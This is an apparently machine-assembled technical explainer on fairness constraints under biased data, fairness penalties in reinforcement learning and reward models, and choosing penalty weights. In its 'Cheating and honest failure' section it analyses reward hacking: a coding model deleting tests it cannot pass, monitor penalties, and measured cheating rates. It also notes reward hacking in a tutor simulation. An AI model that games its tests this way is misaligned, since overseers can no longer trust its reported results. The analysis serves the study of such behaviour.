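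When a group is under-represented, demographic parity fails to recover h* because the missing people change the group's acceptance rate, but it can still be much better than no constraint. In the first worked case, h* accepts half of group A but only 50 of the 120 people left in group B's records (42%). To match the rates, the firm also accepts one in seven of B's weak applicants. True accuracy is then 66.1%, slightly below the best possible but well above the unconstrained rule's 62.5%.

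Demographic parity can recover h* under label bias, although Blum and Stangl call it inadequate there as well. Mislabelling removes no one from the records, so h* still accepts the same share of each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives conditions under which demographic parity recovers h*. With label bias alone, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. The result also covers under-representation, but the proof computes acceptance rates over the original population, which a firm could do only if it knew about the applicants missing from its records.

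### Beyond two kinds of applicant

In the worked case every applicant has either a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of being suitable. Real applicants are more varied. Sharma and Deshpande approach this by asking what the bias does to each person's apparent chance. If q is the true chance for a member of group B, the chance according to the records is

(1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c)

where c is the share of unsuitable people that the records keep, divided by the share of suitable people they keep before any mislabelling. In the worked case c = 3 and ν = 0, so the apparent chance falls from 2/3 to 2/5 for strong applicants and from 1/3 to 1/7 for weak ones.

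The formula preserves order, so the bias never makes a weaker applicant in group B look better than a stronger one. The unconstrained firm goes wrong only because it requires an apparent chance above 1/2, which no one in group B has. Equal opportunity in effect lowers the cut-off for group B, and any cut-off between 1/7 and 2/5 gives h*. This result depends heavily on the wide gap between strong and weak applicants. If chances varied smoothly, a slightly misplaced cut-off would misjudge the people near it.

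Sharma and Deshpande relax the original assumptions in several ways, such as letting the probability of a mistake vary from person to person, up to a limit δ (delta) below 1/2, if base rates stay equal. The recovery conditions are then the same, with δ in place of η. When the noise is constant, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

For arbitrary populations, the learned rule is compared with one that can abstain, for a penalty, when a person's chance is between δ and 1 − δ. A firm might send such cases to a human. If the best abstaining rule satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, then under the same conditions constrained learning makes the same decision in all of those cases. The guarantee doesn't cover borderline applicants, and there may be many of them.

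Another of their theorems covers firms that can choose only from a limited family of rules. It assumes that the best rule in the family stays best when the data change slightly, and that the records keep suitable and unsuitable members of group B at nearly equal rates. In the worked case, the records keep a third of the suitable people and all of the unsuitable ones, so the theorem would apply only if the best rule stayed best under very large changes to the data.

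### When the constraint costs true accuracy

If the records are accurate and h* violates the constraint, enforcing the constraint must lower true accuracy, because no rule is more accurate than h*. This can easily happen when base rates differ.

Suppose the firm has accurate records for all 720 applicants, but only a quarter of group B's applications are strong, compared with half of group A's. With η still at 1/3, h* accepts 30 of the 75 suitable people in group B (40%) and 180 of 270 in group A (67%). Accepting 60 of B's weak applicants, of whom 20 are suitable and 40 are not, satisfies equal opportunity with the smallest loss of accuracy, from 66.7% to 63.9%.

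The constraint can lower true accuracy even when the records are biased. If two-thirds of the suitable people in this smaller pool of talent are also missing from the records, the unconstrained firm rejects everyone in group B and its true accuracy is 64.6%. Under equal opportunity, the firm still finds it best to keep accepting group A's strong applicants. To match that rate, it again accepts too many weak applicants from group B, which lowers its true accuracy to 63.9%.

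The noise matters too, because if h* made no mistakes, it would accept every suitable person in both groups and satisfy equal opportunity whatever the base rates were. For fairness in a broader sense, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a result by Menon and Williamson that maximum accuracy and maximum fairness are compatible only if the true label is independent of group membership. Blum and Stangl assume this independence, which they say lets them avoid the known impossibility results.

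The firm can't check the assumption using its own records. In the first worked case, 50% of group A and 25% of group B are recorded as suitable. This gap could mean that suitable people are missing from the records or that the groups really differ. If the records were accurate, the constraint would lower true accuracy by 1.5 points instead of raising it by 4.2. The firm therefore needs outside evidence. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

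### Tests against recorded labels

Most experiments measure accuracy against the same kind of labels that the model learned from, so the losses they report are proxy losses.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a method that gives each group its own cut-off after training. The eight evaluations covered areas including criminal justice, lending and health care, and all used recorded labels. Where the study measured accuracy, the loss ranged from about zero to 15.9 percentage points. On law-school data, the demographic-parity constraint removed 96–97% of the gap in all three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points in one model, 14.8 in another and only 1.0 in the third.

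These figures are hard to interpret even as proxy losses. The unconstrained models used a standard cut-off, while the constrained ones used cut-offs chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally however common each is. Part of the loss may come from this change of target rather than the constraint. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model with the same target, which the study did not include.

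On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports 68.1% accuracy without a fairness method and between 59.5% and 67.6% with one. The methods that lost more accuracy were not consistently fairer. The most accurate fairness method cut the equal-opportunity gap from 24.2 points to 13.0, while the least accurate cut it only to 20.5. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) also reports a smaller equal-opportunity gap with a moderate loss of accuracy on two standard data sets, Adult (incomes) and German (credit), and less benefit on COMPAS. Both papers measure accuracy against recorded labels. COMPAS labels record new arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a method that scores lower on this measure may not be worse at predicting who reoffends.

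### Tests against better labels

A direct test needs one set of labels for training and a more trustworthy set for evaluation. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used a dataset of 856 school students with both kinds of label. The researchers trained models on people's guesses about how the students would do at school, then evaluated the models once against those guesses and once against the students' actual results.

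Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when scored against actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the actual results, so choosing a method by its accuracy on biased labels could mean choosing the wrong one. Blum and Stangl's theorem predicts this pattern, but the data set is small, and the actual results may also be somewhat biased.

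Defrance and colleagues also ran the methods on large census data sets whose labels they consider unbiased, though the data may be biased in other ways. Performance generally fell as they tightened the limit on unfairness. But in a test of predicting public health insurance coverage, one method met every limit and still ranked people just as well.

In simulations, researchers know the true labels because they create the bias themselves. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* describes work by Wick and colleagues in which accuracy and fairness rose together when they evaluated models on simulated fair labels. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a more modest result with synthetic data. Its fair method had lower utility than an unconstrained one when measured with biased labels, but about the same true utility and much less discrimination.

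*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) reports less encouraging results on data with added label bias. Two standard fairness methods had smaller fairness violations than two methods designed for noisy labels, but also lower F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The paper concludes that the fairness methods reached their targets by moving decisions away from the true labels. A constraint limits the size of a gap between groups, but the method and the data determine whose predictions change to close it.

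The theorem relies on the larger group's accurate records, and some evidence suggests that these can be a better guide to the smaller group than its own records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) injected label bias and found that it harmed fairness much more than under-representation did, mainly because the model recognised fewer of the disadvantaged group's positive cases. Even with weak label bias, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave fairer results than including its mislabelled records. These tests measured fairness, not accuracy, and leaving out a group makes sense only if a rule learned from the other group also works for it.

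Better data can improve accuracy and fairness without any constraint. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied American property taxes using 26 million home sales. Assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. In simulations, giving the valuation models more information about each property usually made them more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. The study measured accuracy against actual sale prices, which are close to the market values assessors try to estimate.

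## Fairness terms in reinforcement learning and reward models

The firm in the hiring example learned from fixed records, and its decisions did not change anyone's suitability. In lending, by contrast, the loans a bank makes this year affect who looks creditworthy next year, because borrowers who repay get a higher credit score and those who default get a lower one. A fairness rule based only on this year's loans can hurt the people it is meant to help.

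### How equal lending can widen a gap

Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a lending model in which loan decisions affect applicants' later credit scores, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on their score. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) explains that a policy that satisfies a fairness criterion at every step can still widen the credit gap between two groups over time.

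An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. The bank gains $300 or loses $700, as before. Strong applicants repay 90% of the time and weak ones 40%. On average, a loan to a strong applicant earns the bank $200 and raises the applicant's score by 35 points, while a loan to a weak one loses $300 and lowers the score by 40 points. Group A has 300 applicants, 240 of them strong, and Group B has 100, 30 of them strong.

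| Rule | Loans in group B | Average score change, B | Average score change, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 30 strong | +10.5 | +28 |
| Demographic parity | 30 strong, 50 weak | −9.5 | +28 |
| Equal opportunity | 30 strong, about 56 weak | −12 | +28 |

To satisfy demographic parity, the bank makes 50 bad loans in group B at a cost of $15,000, because cutting its lending in group A to 30% would cost $30,000. The size of the larger group, which led the firm towards the right rule in the hiring example, here leads the bank towards loans that damage group B's credit. If repayment depends on credit scores, the damage also makes group B less likely to repay next time.

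The harm depends on who gets the extra loans. With these numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, while the bank needs 70%. On average, lending to someone with a 68% chance would raise their score by 2 points and lose the bank $20, so a fairness rule that got such people loans would help them. The rule hurts the group when it extends loans to people so unlikely to repay that the losses from defaults outweigh the gains.

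In simulations by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, a static equal-opportunity rule left the two groups' score distributions closer together than a profit-only classifier did. After 10,000 loan decisions, the distance between the distributions was 2.71 under the rule and 3.08 under the classifier.

### Charging one decision for a gap

Reinforcement learning can take later effects into account, but this requires identifying which decisions caused them. Suppose a bank's reward subtracts λ times the final gap in approval rates between two groups after 10,000 decisions, half of them in each group. One approval changes its group's rate by 0.02 percentage points. If the bank approves about half of all applicants, chance alone changes the gap by about 1 point from one run to the next, which is about 50 times the effect of a single decision. Discounting adds to the problem because a penalty thousands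 of steps away has almost no weight when the bank makes its first decisions.

A decision's effect on the gap also depends on the other decisions. Approving someone in group B narrows the gap if group B is behind and widens it if group B is ahead, so the policy must be able to observe the current gap.

One solution is to penalize each decision by λ times the change it makes to the running gap. If the bank has approved 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, approving the next applicant in group B cuts the gap from 20 points to about 19.4, which earns a bonus of 0.6λ. Without discounting, these penalties and bonuses add up to λ times the total change in the gap. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, but the final gap remains in the sum, so the penalties can change the best policy. This method covers only approval rates.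 If a loan leads to a default that lowers the borrower's score months later, the algorithm can penalize that at the time of approval only by predicting it.

### Penalties on past and predicted gaps

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fair-PPO, which penalises both past and predicted gaps. Fair-PPO extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. PPO also trains a critic to predict the future reward from each state, and uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

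Fair-PPO subtracts λ times the following penalty from PPO's training objective:

α|G₁ − G₀| + β|V₁ − V₀|

G₁ and G₀ are the average rewards the two groups collected in the last game, and V₁ and V₀ are the critic's average predictions for them from the current state. The penalty weights the past gap by α and the predicted gap by β. If the groups collected 60 and 40, the critic predicts 30 and 25, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the penalty is 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 11.25 before multiplying by λ. The researchers tried five values from 0 to 1 for each weight, giving 25 combinations. Setting both weights to zero gives ordinary PPO.

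The first test was a game in which agents grow and eat berries. One team prefers red berries and the other blue, and half of each team can move only every other turn. Fairness here means that slow and fast agents collect equal rewards. These were the four fairest policies by that measure:

| α | β | Remaining gap | Reward change, slow agents | Reward change, fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | −53% | −56% |
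| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | −50% | −52% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | −47% | −47% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −44% | −45% |

La Malfa and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the reward gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%, and they note that slow agents lost reward too. But because the gap is a difference in rewards, any policy that halves everyone's reward also halves the gap. With both weights at 1, the slow agents, whom the penalty was supposed to help, lost 47% of their reward. The fast agents also lost 47%, so the ratio between the two groups' rewards did not change.

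In a later version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the fairest policies in the berry game spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps other agents. The penalty therefore seems to have changed behaviour and not just reduced activity. A small gap between slow and fast agents can still mean little. FEN, an earlier fairness method, had the smallest gap, but its agents ate berries until the supply ran out.

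The later version adds a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three learning agents assign escorts, send patients to wards and move doctors between wards. The penalty applies to the gap between patients with and without a mobility impairment.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap | Sent to the best ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 | 6.0% |
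| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 27.6% |

The fairest setting cut the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients than PPO. One of the other settings made the gap slightly wider. SOTO, an earlier method that optimises a measure of social welfare, had a wider gap than PPO but treated more than twice as many patients, so most impaired patients would probably prefer it.

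Fairness is an end in itself in both simulations. The berry game measures only the agents' rewards and how equally they share them. The hospital figures are closer to a true objective because they count treated patients, but some of the differences may be due to chance. In a separate comparison of patients with the same priority, PPO without a penalty treated 63.9 patients a day, compared with 105.9 in the table above. In that comparison, the penalty narrowed the gap for low-priority patients but not for medium-priority ones.

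Differentiating the objective as printed gives the α term no influence on the update, because the past gap is fixed once a game is over. The β term has some influence, but its most direct effect is to make the critic's predictions more equal, which is easier than making the rewards equal.

This might explain why La Malfa and colleagues found no clear trend in the berry game as either weight increased. But when they trained for equal rewards within each team, a policy with α = 1 and β = 0 earned less than half as much reward as PPO. A term with no influence could not have caused this. Either the code applies the penalty differently from the formula, or results vary widely between training runs. Repeating each setting several times would help show which.

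### A penalty in the reward or in the advantage

Designers can also subtract the fairness penalty from the reward or the advantage. If approving an applicant has an advantage of 5 but widens the gap enough to incur a penalty of 2, the adjusted advantage is 3.

If the fairness penalty is part of the reward, the critic includes it in the return it predicts. The critic learns which states tend to lead to further penalties, so an approval can lose value because of fairness gaps that appear much later. If the designers instead subtract the penalty from the advantage, the critic continues to predict profit alone. For example, a penalty of 2 lowers an approval's advantage from 5 to 3. This gives the policy a clear signal about the decision that widened the gap, but an approval that widens the gap hundreds of steps later isn't penalized for it unless the fairness measure predicts that effect.

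In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), Yu and colleagues regularized the advantage so they wouldn't have to redesign the reward. They tested the method on simulated loan approval, incident monitoring and vaccine distribution, and report higher utility and fewer fairness violations than earlier strategies in all three. Fairness was again a goal in itself, and the simulators provided the measure of utility.

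Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared this method with their own, which adds a learned correction to the reward. Training adjusts the correction so that applicants at the same position within their groups, such as the median, bring the bank similar rewards. They also tested a Lagrangian version of PPO, which sets the penalty weight during training. In the table, recall is the share receiving loans among applicants who would repay, so equal recall across groups means equal opportunity. Group 2 is the disadvantaged group.

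| Method | Bank's return | Credit gap | Recall, group 1 | Recall, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a fairness term | 3,869 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Learned correction in the reward | 3,568 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty in the advantage | 3,366 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,440 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The reward correction did best on every fairness measure and reduced the bank's return by 8%. Its return was also much more consistent, with a 95% confidence interval of ±37, compared with ±433 for the advantage penalty. However, this doesn't show that the reward is the better place for a fairness term, because the advantage penalty targeted gaps in recall while the correction targeted differences in reward. A recall of 1.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because a bank can achieve it by approving everyone.

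Credit scores predict repayment imperfectly, partly because some people have low scores only for lack of a credit history. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which repayment also depends on a hidden trait, conscientiousness. PPO earned 2,013 alone and 2,082 with the reward correction. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the correction did not measurably reduce the bank's earnings.

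The results were similar in simulated college admissions, where applicants can pay to raise their test scores but one group has less money. PPO alone admitted 22% of the applicants in the poorer group who would have succeeded. The reward correction raised this to 100% with almost no loss of return, while the advantage penalty raised it to 74% and lowered the return by about 11%.

The full version of their method also changes the credit scores that the lending agent sees, for example by giving disadvantaged borrowers a larger increase when they repay. The gap in these adjusted scores was much smaller than the gap in the scores that determined repayment, so evaluating the policy on the adjusted scores would overestimate its effect. The adjustment also barely changed the real gap, which was 2.24 with it and 2.22 with the reward correction alone.

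### A fairness constraint on the reward model

In these simulations, designers write the original reward. For language models, a reward model often learns it from people's choices between answers, so it can also learn the raters' prejudices. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARO, which tries to correct this by constraining the reward model. Fairness is therefore partly a way to repair the proxy, as in the work on biased labels, and partly an end in itself.

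If people preferred answer w to answer l, a reward model that scores them r(w) and r(l) gives that choice the probability

p = σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, with equal scores giving 50%. Standard training maximises the average logarithm of p. FARO adds a limit on how much the average p can differ between groups, which designers can define by the people in the prompt or by the user. If the model gives an average of 75% to the preferred answers in one group and 65% in another, a limit of 2 points rules it out. Training adjusts a multiplier for each limit.

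Choi and colleagues call this constraint demographic parity, although it is closer to equal accuracy, since p measures agreement with the raters. Of the other two versions, one compares groups separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly, and the other compares them separately for each value of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

When there are many groups, FARO reduces computation by comparing each group only with a chosen anchor group instead of comparing every pair. Nine groups then need 8 comparisons instead of 36. This loosens the limit between the other groups. If each may differ from the anchor by 2 points, two of them may differ from each other by up to 4.

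FARO constrains average probabilities because a count of correct rankings provides no gradient for training. The gap in average probabilities between groups is not, in general, an upper bound on the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues claim it is. Suppose the model gives a probability of 60% to every preferred answer in group A, and gives 90% to half of those in group B and 30% to the rest. The average is 60% in both groups, but the model ranks every pair correctly in group A and only half of them in group B.

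The paper's main guarantee limits how far the gap in the reward model can exceed its tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring constants and minor factors, the excess is at most

ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ)/n)

Here ρ is the error left by each round of training, R is the largest multiplier allowed, T is the number of rounds and n is the size of the smallest group. Halving the last term requires four times as much data from that group. The proof averages the model's parameters over all the rounds and uses convexity to show that the average meets the limits. The guarantee does not cover the language models in the experiments, because neural networks lack this convexity. FARO's algorithm also starts each round from new random parameters, so averaging the parameters may produce a useless model.

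### From a fair reward to a fair policy

A fair reward model is useful only if the system trained on it behaves fairly. Choi and colleagues state a theorem that a policy trained on a FARO reward is at least as fair, up to a small error, as one trained on an unconstrained reward from the same reference policy. They argue that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in the policy's probabilities, so a smaller reward gap must produce a smaller policy gap. This conclusion does not follow, because the reference policy may have its own gap.

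Suppose a policy chooses between a preferred answer and one alternative. Training rewards it for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from the reference policy. If the penalty's weight is 1, the best policy's odds of giving the preferred answer are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the reward model's odds.

| Odds of the preferred answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2:1 (67%) | 1:1 (50%) |
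| Unconstrained reward model | 2:1 (67%) | 4:1 (80%) |
| Policy trained on it | 4:1 (80%) | 4:1 (80%) |
| Fair reward model | 3:1 (75%) | 3:1 (75%) |
| Policy trained on it | 6:1 (86%) | 3:1 (75%) |

The unconstrained reward happens to cancel the reference policy's bias. The fair reward leaves that bias in place, so the resulting policy has an 11-point gap instead of none. A fair reward may often produce a fair policy, but designers have to measure fairness in the policy itself.

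Choi and colleagues also show that the policy's gap is at most the reference policy's gap plus √(2D), where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Even a small movement of D = 0.02 therefore allows the gap to grow by up to 20 points.

The experiments were encouraging, but they did not use reinforcement learning to test the theorem. On census data about employment, the demographic-parity version of FARO reduced the gap from 3.7 points to 0.7. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% without the constraint, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

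The researchers trained reward models for three small language models on PRISM, a set of human preferences grouped by raters' backgrounds, and used the reward models to choose between answers. One test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. When a question gives too little information to answer, the correct choice is "unknown". On these ambiguous questions, the demographic-parity version reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Phi-3-Mini's bias score fell from 11.9 to 9.2, and its accuracy rose from 42.1% to 46.6%. Across all versions and models, the largest loss of accuracy on BBQ was 1.9 points.

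Because BBQ has known correct answers, these results measure part of the true objective. But Choi and colleagues compared FARO with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the new preference data.

### Evening out the rewards

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "fairness" in a broader sense in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They call rewards unfair when scores differ systematically between kinds of data, such as long and short answers, or prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Unequal treatment of social groups is one such case. They aim to repair the proxy without designing a separate penalty for each bias.

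For each pair of answers, let the margin a be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. The main measure of fairness over a set of pairs is

F = (sum of the margins)² / (sum of the squared margins)

Two pairs with margins of 2 and 2 give F = 16/8 = 2, the maximum for two pairs. Margins of 1 and 3 give 16/10 = 1.6. The additive method maximises U + αF, where U is the usual training objective, the average log probability given to the preferred answers. The multiplicative method maximises U × F^γ. The weights α and γ control how strongly F affects each objective.

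As printed, with a positive γ, the multiplicative formula favours less even margins. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so U is negative, and multiplying it by a larger F makes the objective worse. Dividing U by F^γ would have the intended effect. The published results may come from code that differs from the formula.

A more basic limitation of both methods is that they can't detect a bias that shifts all the scores for a prompt equally. If a reward model adds 3 points to every answer to a prompt about helpfulness, the margins don't change, so neither does F. The shift doesn't affect which answer scores best for that prompt, but it matters when designers compare scores across prompts to select training data. Equal margins can also conflict with FARO's aim of capturing how strongly people prefer one answer to another, because some answers are only slightly better than the alternative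 and should have small margins.

The additive and multiplicative methods both made scores more consistent across helpfulness and harmlessness data and across answers of different lengths. They also reduced the difference in scores between more and less stereotypical sentences. Accuracy at predicting human preferences hardly changed. On RewardBench, a standard test, it was 78.1% for the ordinary reward model, 78.4% for the additive method and 77.5% for the multiplicative one.

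Ouyang and colleagues also applied the methods to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of answers. R-DPO is an existing method that penalises only length.

| Method | LLaMA3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| DPO, additive fairness | 20.5% | 21.1% |
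| DPO, multiplicative fairness | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| R-DPO | 20.9% | 20.0% |

Both fairness methods scored higher than DPO, though the scores came from an automatic judge, which is itself a proxy for what people want. As α increased from 0 to 0.15, scores rose and then fell, and the researchers chose 0.1. R-DPO scored between the two fairness methods for both language models, so on this measure a general fairness term worked about as well as a penalty for one known bias.

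## Setting a fixed penalty weight

A fixed penalty weight λ stays the same throughout training. Designers can estimate a value before training, then train at several values around it. The estimate works best when the aim is to make an exploit unprofitable. When the aim is to hold the cost at a level above zero, the right weight is much harder to find and may not exist.

### Put reward and cost on known scales

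The right weight depends on the units of the reward and the cost. In the lending example, the compromise rule overtakes the profit rule at about $286 per percentage point of gap. If the bank records the gap as a fraction (0.20 instead of 20), the same penalty needs a weight of about $28,600. Doubling every reward doubles the weight required, and so does halving the cost of each violation. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) shows the second effect in a small grid world where the agent should avoid holes. When the researchers lowered the cost of a hole, they needed a larger weight to get similar behaviour.

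Some training algorithms rescale the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose four attempts each earn a reward of 1, and one of them also incurs a cost of 1. With a penalty weight of λ, the penalised rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The penalised attempt scores −1.73 for any positive λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

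This probably explains a result in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which tested nine weights from 0 to 1 on a penalty for touching lava. When the researchers subtracted the penalty before rescaling, even the smallest positive weight, 0.01, cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. When they instead rescaled the reward and the cost separately and then combined them, adding a second penalty, for the battery, increased lava visits at lava weights of 0.5 or less, so the sizes of the weights mattered again.

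### Find the break-even weight

An exploit stops paying when the penalty cancels its gain. The break-even weight is

λ = (R_exploit − R_honest) / (C_exploit − C_honest)

where R is the proxy return and C is the total cost of each course of action. The honest alternative should be something the system can actually learn to do. If the designers use the return of an expert, they will underestimate the weight that a beginner needs, because a beginner gives up more reward by abandoning the exploit.

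Imperfect detection raises the break-even weight. Suppose a detector flags 80% of exploits and 5% of honest work. The expected penalty is higher for an exploit than for honest work by 0.75 times the weight, so an exploit that gains 1 needs a weight above 1.33. Delay also raises the break-even weight. If the penalty arrives t steps after the gain, discounting multiplies it by γ^t, so the designers have to divide the weight by γ^t to compensate. This is why a weight of 2 did not quite deter Osei's robot from hoarding dirt that it picked up 14 steps before the end.

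### Cheating and honest failure

Consider a coding system that earns 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 when it fails. It can cheat by deleting a test that it can't pass, and a monitor charges λ for every cheat it detects. If the monitor makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1 |
| Pass by cheating | 1 − λ |
| Honest failure | 0 |

An honest pass earns more than a cheat at any positive penalty weight λ. But on a problem the system can't solve, the alternative to cheating is an honest failure. A cheat earns more than an honest failure when λ is below 1 and the same when λ is 1, so cheating is the worst outcome only when λ is above 1.

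If the system would solve a problem honestly with probability p, an honest attempt earns an average reward of p, so cheating earns more whenever λ is below 1 − p. A weight of 0.5 is therefore enough for problems that the system solves more than half the time, but too small for harder ones. Most problems may be hard early in training, so the system may learn to cheat before it learns to program.

Under GRPO, the order of the rewards can matter more than the distances between them. In a group that contains only cheats and honest failures, a weight of 1.1 discourages cheating exactly as strongly as a weight of 10, while a weight of 0.9 encourages it just as strongly. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with GRPO and a penalty based on a monitor's score. Cheats made up 1–5% of the model's passing solutions at weights of 2 and 10, 30% at a weight of 1, and 81%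 at a weight of 0.5, which was about the same as with no penalty.

### Sweep around the estimate

The break-even weight depends on guesses about what the system can learn, so designers need to test it. They usually train at several weights spaced by a constant factor, such as 3 or 10, because they may not even know its order of magnitude.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses explicit rules to choose the weight. The researchers tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. For each task, they set an upper limit at the last weight before the average return fell to 75% or less of its value without a penalty. The limit was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. They then discarded any weight up to the limit whose return was clearly lower than with no penalty, and chose the remaining weight with the fewest violations.

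Setting the rules in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering result. But both rules protect the proxy return, which is a mistake if the system earns much of that return by exploiting the proxy. If an exploit supplies 40% of the proxy return and nothing replaces it, the first rule rejects every weight that eliminates the exploit. In that case, designers should apply the rules to the true return, measured on a sample of the system's behaviour.

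A sweep can also be too small to trust. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) compares a method that adjusts its weights with one that keeps them fixed. The researchers picked the fixed weights by trying four settings for 250 episodes with a single random seed. If a different seed would have favoured another setting, the fixed method was at a disadvantage in the comparison.

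Sometimes the results hardly vary across the sweep. *MC-CPO* (2026) studies a simulated tutor that earns reward for keeping students engaged, with penalties for harm to their learning. In the larger experiments, varying the penalty weight from 0.05 to 5 made no difference. Designers shouldn't be reassured by a flat sweep until they know the reason. Every weight may be above the break-even point, every weight may be below it, or the agent may rarely trigger the penalty. According to the paper, reward hacking can remain optimal when the engagement reward outweighs the penalties.

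Designers then plot each trained policy with its average cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. The upper edge of these points approximates the trade-off curve. A weight of λ selects the point where a line of slope λ touches the curve from above. Suppose the best return at an average cost of x is 10√x. The slope is then 5/√x, so a cost limit of 4 requires a weight of 2.5. On a curve like this one, where each extra unit of cost adds less return than the last, every limit has a weight that enforces it, and designers can read that weight off the plot as the slope at the limit.

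### Where one weight fails

Other trade-off curves have straight stretches, and a fixed weight cannot hold the cost at a chosen level on those. The simplest example has one state and two actions:

- Action A earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1.
- Action B earns nothing and costs nothing.

Suppose the average cost must be at most 0.3. The best policy chooses A 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.3. With a fixed weight λ, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0. Any weight below 1 makes the system always choose A, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 makes it always choose B, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same. This is a simpler version of the bank's earlier difficulty with a 3-point gap.

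If the limit were zero instead of 0.3, any weight above 1 would work. This is why a wide range of weights can work for a penalty on cheating, while a penalty meant to hold a fairness gap at 3 points may have no correct weight.

The system in this example can randomise, but a trained classifier is usually a single fixed model, and its trade-off curve can bend the wrong way, so that moderate compromises look worse than either extreme. In *Position*, Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only setting is an angle x between 0° and 90°. The loss is cos x, and sin x must not exceed a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best allowed setting is 30°. Training with a fixed penalty minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight.

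| Setting | Loss | Cost | Total, c = 0.58 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |

The right policy, 30°, never has the lowest total, whatever the penalty weight c. When c is below 1, training ends at 90°, which violates the requirement. When c is above 1, it ends at 0°, which satisfies the requirement but has the greatest possible loss. Even setting c to 0.58, the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, leads to 90°. In the two-action example, by contrast, the right policy ties for the lowest total at one weight.

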